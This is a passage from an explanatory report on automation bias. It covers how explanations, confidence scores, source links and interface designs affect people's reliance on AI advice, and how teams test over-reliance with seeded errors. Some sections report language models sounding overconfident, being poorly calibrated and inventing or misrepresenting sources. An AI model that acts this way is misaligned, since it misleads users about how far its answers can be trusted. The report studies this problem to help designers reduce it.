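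Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then an explanation. Adding the explanation did not improve accuracy over the prediction alone, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model increased confidence in its answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

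### The 2025 review

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the experiments were in health care. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias.

In one experiment, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heat maps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI. The heat maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest of the image.

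It is also hard to judge how much detail an explanation should give. Among 1,403 people choosing job applicants, complex explanations increased mental effort and did not offset the harm from wrong advice. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In another experiment, on chemotherapy prescriptions, none of the four formats tested significantly improved people's ability to detect wrong recommendations.

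Romeo and Conti describe these results in words and do not combine them into an average effect, so a design team can't use their review to estimate how much harm or good to expect. They also excluded conference proceedings, where researchers publish much of their work on how people use computers.

### Transparency and car prices

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the psychological process by which explanations mislead people. The 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers randomly assigned 102 participants to see how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer, while the other 98 saw no explanation. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input so that it was right only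 half the time.

After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. The table shows how perceived transparency related to changes of answer, with zero meaning no relationship. The two indirect figures in the last column are calculated from the study's other coefficients.

| Relationship with perceived transparency | Right answer changed to wrong | Wrong answer changed to right |
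|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 | 0.029 (not significant) |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.211 | 0.062 (not significant) |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.217 | 0.083 (not significant) |
| Overall | 0.173 | 0.174 |

Perceived transparency was directly associated with giving up fewer right answers, as intended. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both were associated with giving up more right answers. These indirect relationships outweighed the direct one. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

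This is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears. The researchers randomised the explanations but not how transparent people found the AI, and people who often followed the AI might have rated it as clearer afterwards. The explanations themselves correlated only weakly with harmful changes (0.105), which could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

The AI's accuracy also matters. When there are two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so there is no reason to expect greater reliance on it to help. Participants changed an average of 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones. The same increase in reliance on a 98% accurate model would probably have improved their results.

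### Reasons that users can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Under the checking inequality, this means it must make a check take less effort or be more likely to reveal an error. They give two examples that look almost identical on a screen because both highlight a piece of text.

In one example, a user asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted reference work that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The user can confirm the answer in a few seconds by reading that sentence, without any other knowledge.

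In the other, the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. The reviewer does praise both, but then criticises the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The user can only discover this by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to save them.

An explanation can also let the user confirm an answer but not rule it out. For example, a valid path drawn through a maze proves that a route exists, but a path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is no other route. To check which of three exits is nearest, the user needs the shortest path to each exit, because a path to only one proves very little.

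Even a poor system can be useful if users can check its answers easily. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. The person accepts the AI's answer when a check confirms it and otherwise works alone, so the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Fok and Weld also compared 29 results from earlier research. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. There was no such improvement in 21 of the other 24 cases. There was an improvement in the remaining three, but people did as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations were checkable, with the results available to them. Independent judges who had not seen the results would have provided a stronger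 test.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also supports the use of specific evidence in explanations. When people answered questions with AI partners, explanations that referred to particular evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with mazes. Across five experiments, 731 people recruited online had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies.

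In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The highlighting had no clear effect in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 by 50 it made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. The estimated reductions for the three sizes were 0.2, 0.9 and 1.7 on a statistical model's scale, which does not translate directly into percentages.

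People could solve a small maze about as quickly as they could check a path through it, so highlighting the path as an explanation saved them little time. In a large maze, following the highlighted path was far easier than searching for a route. The explanation helped when checking took much less effort than doing the task unaided.

The later experiments support this account:

- Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace each step on the maze.
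- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one on correcting spelling and grammar, in which explanations also reduced over-reliance and full explanations reduced it more than partial ones.

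However, mazes suit explanations unusually well. Every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, a line through a wall, which participants could recognise without special knowledge. A wrong dose comes with no such visible mistake. The blue path would be even harder to reproduce in other systems, because the software would have to detect its own mistake.

The experiments therefore give a design team a way to test an explanation before building it. The team can time how long users take to do the task alone and how long they take to check the explanation, then count how many planted errors the check reveals. If checking the explanation takes about as long as doing the task alone, the explanation is unlikely to reduce over-reliance.

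### Confidence displays

When a system can't give a reason that users can check, it may still be able to show which answers are more likely to be wrong. A confidence display gives a figure such as "80% sure" or a label such as "low confidence". The figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so about 80% of the outputs marked "80% sure" should be right.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs. Users have time to check 300, so they check those with the lowest confidence.

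| Confidence shown | Outputs | Wrong if the system is calibrated | Wrong if its highest scores are overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 35 | 105 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | 185 |

If the system is calibrated, the 300 checks cover 80 of the 115 errors, or 70%. Checking 300 outputs at random would cover about 35, so the display more than doubles the number of errors covered for the same amount of work.

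In the last column, the system is right only 85% of the time when it displays 95%. This might happen because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. The 300 checks still cover 80 errors, but 105 go unchecked instead of 35. Users have no way of noticing, because the screen looks the same.

AI models are often overconfident. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites Guo and colleagues (2017), who found that modern neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, are poorly calibrated. It also cites a study in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses with an AI that displayed its confidence than with one that did not, so an imperfect confidence score can still help.

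A confidence score can be well calibrated overall and still be misleading for some kinds of case. If the Kronoberg ECG software had displayed "91% sure" beside every report, the score would have been calibrated overall, but doctors could not have learned from it that reports of flutter were much less reliable than reports of fibrillation. A useful score has to be lower for the kinds of report that are more often wrong, and the team should test its calibration separately for each important group of cases.

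Users also have to interpret the confidence score correctly. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (about 5.6). The type of explanation made no difference to their confidence. If users take on the system's confidence in this way, they will tend to be confident in wrong decisions when the system is confident but wrong.

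People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was correct. Their predictions improved when the AI was overconfident, when it was underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. This suggests that confidence scores do not need to be perfectly calibrated if users get enough practice. But a doctor may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a diagnosis was right, and a software update could make the old correction wrong.

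Confidence scores take almost no time to read, but users mainly need to understand what the percentage refers to and remember that a high score is not evidence from a second source.

### Uncertainty and sources in language-model answers

Language models usually answer in fluent prose, which may not include a confidence score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that people take plain statements as confident ones, so "the dose is 500 mg" sounds certain however likely it is to be wrong. Training may contribute to this apparent certainty, because developers train models partly on people's preferences, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research suggesting that people prefer answers that sound certain.

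Developers can have a model write "I'm not sure" or highlight the doubtful parts of an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some but not all such signals have helped people rely on models appropriately. The wording also has to be calibrated, because users will learn to ignore "I'm not sure" if a model adds it to most of its right answers.

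Kim and colleagues asked 308 participants to answer difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance with real AI products. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but users could not have depended on this clue because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

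Links can help because they lead to evidence outside the answer, but only if people follow them and the sources are good. Both explanations and links made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

In ordinary use, people rarely check the references a chatbot gives. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references in each. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

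Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied 20 people using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants did not feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used, so they could have missed an error that Copilot had repeated from those sources.

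The sources themselves may be poor. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a national referendum. Experts objected to at least one source in over a third of the answers based on web searches, nearly always because they considered it untrustworthy or irrelevant. The quality of an answer did not indicate the quality of its sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) adds that models can misrepresent a real source or invent one.

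A designer could make checking easier by displaying the relevant passage beside each claim, as in the Einstein example. People hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, which suggests they prefer a quick preview to opening a page. Ordinary software should copy the passage from the original document, because a model that writes the quotation itself could get it wrong. Users would still have to judge whether the source is reliable and whether the passage is taken out of context.

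### Raw data beside the advice

Explanations and confidence scores usually come from the same software as the advice. If that software doesn't account for something, its explanation will probably omit it too. Independent evidence comes from another source, such as a laboratory test, a radar display or a patient's own account.

The simplest approach is to put the raw data beside the advice, as the prescribing aid does with the kidney result. This works well when the data are easy to read. A doctor can compare a dose with one number in seconds, but reading an ECG takes longer and requires training that many users lack.

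Summaries can discourage people from looking further. Romeo and Conti report that in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, some participants saw one overall score for each applicant and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those who saw the single score spent less time on the first levels of the dashboard, although their choices were no worse. Separate scores take longer to read but can show a weakness that an overall score hides.

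Raw data can also be wrong in the same way as the advice. If a nurse attaches the ECG electrodes in the wrong places, both the trace and the computer's diagnosis will be misleading. The team therefore has to find out where each piece of evidence comes from before treating it as an independent check.

Users may also need help to interpret the data. In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022), which Romeo and Conti summarise, 40 university students evaluated loans with an AI. Those with additional knowledge about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. A designer could give general practitioners similar help by displaying the features of a normal heart rhythm next to the patient's ECG.

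Past cases are another source of evidence. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) tested a system that showed orthopaedists similar earlier cases, including some that contradicted their first assessment. It offered no interpretation of the X-ray, leaving the conclusion to the doctor. But the software still determines which cases count as similar, so the evidence is only partly independent. Comparing several X-rays also takes time.

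### Data the system ignored

An explanation describes the data that a system used, but an error may come from something it left out. Kirwan's requirements for aviation therefore include checking whether users can see both what the system used and what it left out. The prescribing aid might display "Not used: nurse's notes, results from other hospitals". A doctor who knows that the patient has stopped drinking fluids, which can harm the kidneys, would then realise that the aid has not taken this into account.

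Designers can't list all the information a system doesn't use, so they should include only data that could change the recommendation and that users might expect the system to have considered. A notice should appear only when the record contains something relevant, such as a new nurse's note.

These notes take little time to read, but users have to recognise which omission matters, and designers can list only the omissions they know about. The control-tower assistant could have displayed "unannounced aircraft not included" only because analysts had already identified that problem.

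### Ecological interface design

Users given raw data often have to do difficult calculations in their heads. Ecological interface design, which the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for complex systems such as power plants, tries to spare them this work. The display shows the state of the underlying process and the limits it has to stay within, so users can see a problem without doing the calculations themselves.

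An ordinary display for a tank with one pipe in and one pipe out shows the two flow rates and the water level as separate numbers. An ecological display combines them so that the operator can see whether the level is changing as it should, given the flows. If the flows are equal but the level is falling, there is a leak or a faulty sensor. The operator can recognise this even if nobody anticipated the fault or programmed an alarm for it.

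The prescribing aid could apply the same idea to the amount of drug in the body. Suppose the standard dose is 500 mg every 12 hours, and more than 1,000 mg in the body is unsafe. If each dose enters the body at once and the body removes half of the drug every h hours, the amount just after a dose eventually levels off at

500 ÷ (1 − 0.5^(12/h))

With healthy kidneys and h = 6, this is about 667 mg. With poor kidneys and h = 24, it is about 1,707 mg. The screen would show this as a curve, with a line across it at 1,000 mg. For the patient with poor kidneys, the curve would cross the line at the third dose, so the doctor would see both that the suggested dose is too high and when it would become dangerous. If the doctor tried 250 mg instead, the new curve would level off at about 854 mg, below the line.

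A similar display for the control tower could show each aircraft's expected position on a timeline and shade the minimum safe gap around it, so that an unsafe order would appear as an overlap. Jaffe wanted a climb and descent indicator for the AEGIS air defence system, which would have been a small step in the same direction.

This method requires a process with known limits. Engineers can describe how water flows or how quickly a drug leaves the body, but no comparable law defines a safe boundary for hiring someone or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Designers must also analyse the process in detail, which makes these displays expensive to develop.

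An ecological display needs accurate, current data. The drug curve uses the kidney result, so an outdated result would make a dangerous dose look safe. The display should give the date of the result and show a range when the patient's response is uncertain. Romeo and Conti list no ecological displays among the aids used in the 35 experiments they reviewed, so their review provides no evidence on how well these displays reduce automation bias.

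### What each display demands of users

The best choice depends partly on how much time and skill users have. The times below are rough judgements, which a team should replace with measurements from its own users.

| What the screen shows | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| How much each input contributed | Seconds to read, but often as long as the whole task to verify | Enough to recognise that a plausible reason is not sufficient |
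| A passage or path that proves the answer | Seconds | Little, if the source is reliable |
| A confidence score | Almost none, plus the checks that a low score prompts | Understanding what the score means and where it may be wrong |
| Links to sources | Often minutes per link | Judging the source and whether it supports the claim |
| Raw data | Seconds for one number, minutes for a complex image | Often as much as doing the task unaided |
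| Data the system ignored | Seconds, if the list is short | Knowing which omissions could change the answer |
| An ecological display | A glance once users know it, but time to learn | Understanding the process and its limits |

Beginners often need the most protection from wrong advice but are least able to use raw data. A specialist may prefer the full ECG trace, while a general practitioner may need the one section that contradicts the diagnosis. To select that section, the software must detect a possible error, or a designer must know in advance where errors usually appear. If the software misses an error and the designer did not anticipate it, the general practitioner still needs someone who can read the whole trace.

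## Testing for over-reliance before and after release

Displays and prompts chosen on good evidence may still fail to prevent over-reliance among a team's own users. To find out, the team has to give those users wrong advice and record how they respond. It also has to keep checking after release, because both the software and users' habits change.

### Why trust ratings and accuracy are not enough

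The easiest things to measure are how much users say they trust a system and how often their final decisions are right. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings such as trust or confidence, and 16 measured accuracy. Neither measure shows what users did when the advice was wrong.

In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) tested 26 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK with prescribing software whose advice was wrong 30% of the time. Afterwards, nine described the advice as reliable. Four described it as unreliable, but all four had changed some of their answers after seeing it, and two had changed right answers to wrong ones. GPs with more trust in the software changed their answers more often. They also made more changes from right to wrong, but that difference could have been due to chance.

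Accuracy conceals over-reliance because it combines the answers that advice corrects with those it makes wrong. With the advice, the share of right prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, a net gain of 41 prescriptions out of 520. This was the result of 68 answers changing from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong. A team that reported only the net gain would miss the 27 new errors its software had caused.

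### The basic test

To separate the gains from the losses, the team needs to know what each user thought before seeing the advice. The usual test has five steps:

1. Choose realistic cases with an agreed right answer, and prepare both right and wrong advice for each.
2. Decide at random which cases will come with wrong advice for each participant.
3. Ask the participant for an answer.
4. Show the advice and ask for a final answer.
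5. Explain afterwards which advice was wrong.

The seeded errors should resemble the mistakes that the hazard analysis predicts. Random assignment matters because, if the wrong advice always came with the hardest cases, the team could not tell whether the advice or the difficulty had caused users' errors.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that distinguishes four informative outcomes. In each, either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both.

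| Outcome | First answer | Advice | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Right | Wrong | Switches |
| Correct self-reliance | Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer |
| Correct AI reliance | Wrong | Right | Switches |
| Incorrect self-reliance | Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer |

The team can calculate two rates from the number of cases with each outcome:

over-reliance rate = over-reliance ÷ (over-reliance + correct self-reliance)

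correct AI reliance rate = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Many studies report "relative self-reliance" instead of the over-reliance rate. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that users keep when the advice is wrong, so the two rates add up to 100%.

Suppose that doctors testing the invented prescribing aid make 240 decisions, 60 of them with wrong advice.

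| First dose | Suggested dose | Final dose right | Final dose wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | 15 |
| Right | Right | 130 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 18 |

The over-reliance rate is 8 ÷ (8 + 32), or 20%. The correct AI reliance rate is 35 ÷ (35 + 15), or 70%. Doctors who followed every suggestion would score 100% on both, and doctors who ignored every suggestion would score 0% on both. The team wants a low over-reliance rate and a high correct AI reliance rate, so it has to report them together.

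The hospital's 10% limit applies to all wrong doses that doctors accept, not only those counted in the over-reliance rate. In the last row, suppose all 20 doctors had entered the same unsafe standard dose as the aid and 18 of them kept it. Doctors would then have accepted 26 of the 60 wrong doses, or 43%. The hospital should judge safety by the 43%, because a patient would receive a harmful dose in each of those 26 cases. The 20% over-reliance rate is more useful to a designer studying how often doctors abandon a right answer because of the aid.

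For numerical answers such as doses, the team can also measure partial changes. Rosbach and colleagues describe a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first enters 250 mg, sees a suggestion of 500 mg and settles on 400 mg, the weight of advice is (400 − 250) ÷ (500 − 250), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The team should calculate the average separately for right and wrong advice, since a weight of 0.6 is helpful when the advice is right and harmful when it is wrong. The formula doesn't work when the first answer equals the advice, because the divisor is zero.

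### What the two rates leave out

The basic test can't detect omission errors because every case in it comes with advice. If the prescribing aid also warns about dangerous drug combinations, the team could include some that it doesn't flag, and show the same cases to similar doctors who have no aid. If 45% of doctors with the aid miss the danger and 30% of those without it do, the aid accounts for the 15-percentage-point difference. The other 30% of doctors with the aid would probably have missed the danger anyway.

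A comparison group also helps when users might have reached the same wrong answer without advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied an AI assistant that listens to a consultation and continually updates its suggested diagnoses, which leaves no natural moment to ask the doctor for a first answer. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with the assistant and some without. In the consultations without it, the software still produced suggestions, but the doctors couldn't see them.

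When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. An evaluator who simply counted accepted errors would have attributed the whole 55.8% to the assistant, although doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The 17-point difference is a plausible sign of over-reliance, but it could be due to chance in a study of this size. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

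Requiring a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing. If the released product will show its advice immediately, some participants in the trial should see it immediately too. The team can't calculate their over-reliance rate without a first answer, but it can compare how many wrong doses each group accepts.

First answers may not stay independent of the AI either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, which describes an experiment on diagnosing colds, influenza and dengue fever, notes that repeated advice could influence the answers people gave before seeing the next advice. Someone who has seen the AI diagnose dengue many times may start to suggest dengue before seeing the AI's advice. The test would then count possible over-reliance as independent agreement, so the team should compare first answers from early and late in the session.

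### Goddard's prescribing experiment

Goddard's experiment is an early example of the basic test with practising doctors. Each of the 26 GPs worked through 20 written cases online, half of moderate difficulty and half hard. The cases gave the diagnosis, so the GPs only had to decide on treatment. They wrote a prescription in their own words, saw the computer's advice and could then revise it. For each GP, the software randomly chose six cases, three at each level of difficulty, in which to give wrong advice.

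| Before advice | After advice | Cases | Share of all 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |

Goddard gives 5.2% as the main rate of automation bias and notes that it is slightly below the 6% to 11% in earlier studies. These figures are hard to compare because the rate depends on how often the advice is wrong, and the earlier studies did not report this. If GPs behaved the same way but only 5% of the advice was wrong, the rate would fall from 5.2% to 0.9%.

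Dividing by the 156 cases with wrong advice gives 17.3%, which is more informative. The over-reliance rate would be higher, because it leaves out cases where the GP was wrong before seeing the advice. Goddard doesn't report how many of the 156 first answers were right. If about half were, as in the experiment as a whole, the over-reliance rate was about 34%. The same assumption gives a correct AI reliance rate of about 38%. By this estimate, GPs adopted right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice. Goddard reached a similar conclusion because the ratio of helpful to harmful changes was close to the ratio of right to wrong advice.

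Goddard's scoring adds some uncertainty because GPs sometimes named a drug without giving a dose. She counted such an answer as right if the GP later adopted a wrong dose from the computer, and as wrong if the GP later adopted the right dose. This makes the effect of the advice clearer in individual cases, but it can increase the number of changes counted both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A team can avoid the problem by having someone score the first answers without seeing the advice or the final answers.

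Few GPs took part, and they may not have been typical. A mailing company sent invitations to 3,005 GPs, of whom 119 opened the message and 23 clicked through to the study. Goddard also planned to test the effect of time pressure, but had to abandon this because too few GPs took part.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Under the prescribing aid's performance requirement, doctors may accept at most 10% of wrong doses. Even if they reject every wrong dose in a trial, the team still has to rule out chance as the explanation.

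If the true acceptance rate were 10% or higher, the chance of rejecting 29 wrong doses in a row would be at most 0.9^29, or about 0.047. After 29 independent trials without an acceptance, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. Twenty-eight trials are too few, because 0.9^28 is about 0.052, which is above 0.05.

Good designs often fail this test. If doctors accept 5% of wrong doses, half the permitted rate, they have only a 23% chance of accepting none in 29 trials. A test with more trials can allow a few acceptances and still give 95% confidence.

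| Independent trials | Acceptances allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 76 | 3 | 47% | 93% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 29 trials, sees one acceptance and then extends the test to 46, it gives a bad design a second chance to pass.

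The trial also needs to test whether doctors reject more than 5% of correct doses. This takes at least 59 independent cases, but correct doses are much more common than wrong ones, so the trial will normally include enough.

### Why one doctor can't do all the trials

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information, but repeated trials with the same doctor don't, because a doctor who checks the kidney result once will probably check it again.

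Suppose 20% of doctors accept every wrong dose and the rest accept none, so the overall acceptance rate is 20%, twice the limit. If the team tests one doctor with 29 wrong doses, it has an 80% chance of picking a careful doctor and seeing no acceptances. If it tests 29 doctors with one wrong dose each, the chance of seeing no acceptances is 0.8^29, or less than 0.2%.

Real doctors differ less sharply, and a common approximation allows for this:

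effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of seeded errors per doctor, and r is the correlation between one doctor's responses, from 0 (no more alike than different doctors' responses) to 1 (always the same). If r is 0.2, fifteen doctors with two errors each provide 30 trials, equivalent to 25 independent ones. Five doctors with six errors each also provide 30 trials, but these are equivalent to only 15 independent ones. The team would have to estimate r from a pilot or an earlier trial.

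In Goddard's experiment, all 27 changes from a right prescription to a wrong one came from 15 of the 26 GPs. She therefore repeated her main analyses using the GP instead of the prescription as the unit of analysis, and warned that results based on all 520 prescriptions might not apply elsewhere. Similar test cases also limit what a team can learn. If all 29 seeded errors involve the same drug, the test reveals little about how doctors would handle errors with other drugs.

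### Why frequent errors make users alert

The prescribing aid is wrong 5% of the time, so a team that seeded errors at that rate would need 580 suggestions to include 29 errors. At Goddard's rate of 30%, it would need only 97. The shorter trial is cheaper, but doctors who meet so many errors will probably check more carefully than they would at work, so the trial will underestimate over-reliance. By the end of Goddard's experiment, which took about half an hour, 17 of the 26 GPs had doubts about at least some of the advice.

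A team can keep the normal error rate by testing more doctors for less time. Each doctor could receive 15 to 20 right suggestions, then one wrong one, so the team would see how doctors respond before any seeded error has put them on guard. This design also solves the problem of repeated trials, but it needs at least 29 doctors. Goddard's response rate shows how hard they can be to recruit. A hospital that plans to buy the aid could help by giving staff time to take part.

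To learn how doctors behave after months of good advice, the team has to keep measuring after release.

### Reading the logs

After release, the team can log when doctors override the system, which test results they open and how long they take to decide. These logs are easy to collect and cover every doctor, but each entry has more than one possible explanation.

| What the log shows | Possible over-reliance | Other explanations |
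|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | Doctors accept errors | The software makes few errors |
| Very fast acceptance | Doctors don't check | The case is simple, or the doctor had already decided |
| Nobody opened the test results | Doctors skip the evidence | The doctor had seen them on paper or in another program |
| More overrides than before | None | The software is worse, or doctors reject good advice |

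The number of overrides is especially hard to interpret because it can fall by a similar amount whether doctors miss more errors or the software makes fewer. In a shift with 38 right doses and two wrong ones, doctors who accept 10% of wrong doses, the most the limit allows, and reject 5% of right ones would override an average of 3.7 suggestions. If they went back to accepting 60% of wrong doses, the average would fall to 2.7. If an update instead halved the software's errors and doctors remained just as careful, it would fall to 2.85.

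To detect over-reliance, the hospital needs to know which accepted doses were wrong. A pharmacist could recheck a random sample without seeing what the aid suggested. If doctors accept wrong doses at exactly the limit, 1,000 accepted doses should include about 5.5 errors, compared with about 32 if they accept 60% of wrong doses. The hospital could investigate if the pharmacist finds 11 or more errors, which would happen by chance in only about one audit in 40 if doctors were at the limit. The audit detects only errors that the pharmacist can recognise from the record.

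### A chatbot trial that looked for copying

Researchers can also look for signs of over-reliance in what doctors write. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, then gives the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. One group of patients used the chatbot on their own, another used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it.

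Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. The consultations may have been shorter because doctors had better information, or because they asked fewer questions of their own.

To find out whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared 576 notes about patients who had used it with 300 about patients who had not. They trained a program on two-thirds of these notes to tell the groups apart, then tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the chatbot group's notes it found with the share of notes it assigned to that group correctly, was 0.57, about the same as guessing by coin toss would give on this mix of notes. The numbers of diagnoses, tests or treatments that doctors recorded also did not differ significantly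 between the groups.

Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It suggests that they did not copy long passages or change their notes in some other obvious way. But the trial deliberately made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone, so the result may not apply to a chatbot whose text appears in the doctor's own software.

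The result is much weaker evidence about over-reliance. A doctor can accept a wrong diagnosis and write it in the usual style. If 5% of the reports had contained a wrong diagnosis and doctors had accepted every one, only about 29 of the 576 notes would have been affected. A program that looks for general differences between two groups of notes could easily miss them. Tao and colleagues did not seed errors or measure how often doctors accepted wrong suggestions.

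The diagnoses in the chatbot's reports agreed with those in the doctors' notes in 66.7% of cases. Disagreement on history, diagnosis or tests was rare, between 2.8% and 5.7%. In most of the remaining cases, the doctor had not written the relevant part of the note. High agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that doctors followed it, or both.

A future trial could separate these explanations by having every patient use the chatbot but hiding half of the reports from the doctors. Independent experts would identify the reports with wrong diagnoses. If doctors made those wrong diagnoses more often when they could see the report, the report probably caused the errors. Cusacovich and colleagues used the same principle with simulated patients.

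### Seeding errors in live work

Seeded errors would test for over-reliance more directly than logs or notes, but they are too dangerous for a live prescribing aid. Some other fields can use them safely. For example, airport security software can insert an image of a fictional weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. Missing the image puts nobody at risk because the weapon isn't real.

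Hospitals can hold drills with invented patients instead, but even these need precautions. The ethics committee that reviewed Goddard's experiment worried that GPs might remember wrong advice and use it with real patients. Goddard therefore required participants to finish in one sitting, so that nobody could leave after seeing wrong advice and return later. Those who finished saw a list of the errors with the correct answers. GPs also received an automatic email as soon as they logged in, so that anyone who dropped out would still learn that some of the advice had been wrong.

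A hospital that runs regular drills should tell staff that the drills happen but not when. It should use the results to improve the software and training, not to rank individual doctors. Doctors who expect a penalty for accepting one wrong dose could protect themselves by rejecting doubtful suggestions, including many that are right.

Hospitals can also withhold the aid's advice in a small random sample of real cases and compare doctors' decisions in those cases with their decisions in the rest. No doctor sees deliberately wrong advice, but some lose the benefit of correct advice. Withholding advice is easier to justify when working without the aid is still accepted practice and the hospital can show the advice immediately on request.

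### How reliance changes over time

Most experiments measure reliance in a single session, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have paid too little attention to how it develops over time. A team should therefore repeat its seeded-error test, for example after three months and after a year, using new cases each time. The team can also compare experienced users with people who have just started. If only the experienced users have become less careful, long use is a more likely cause than a change in the software.

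Users may also lose skill, which the over-reliance rate may not show. Suppose the team shows doctors 60 wrong doses at release and another 60 a year later.

| | At release | A year later |
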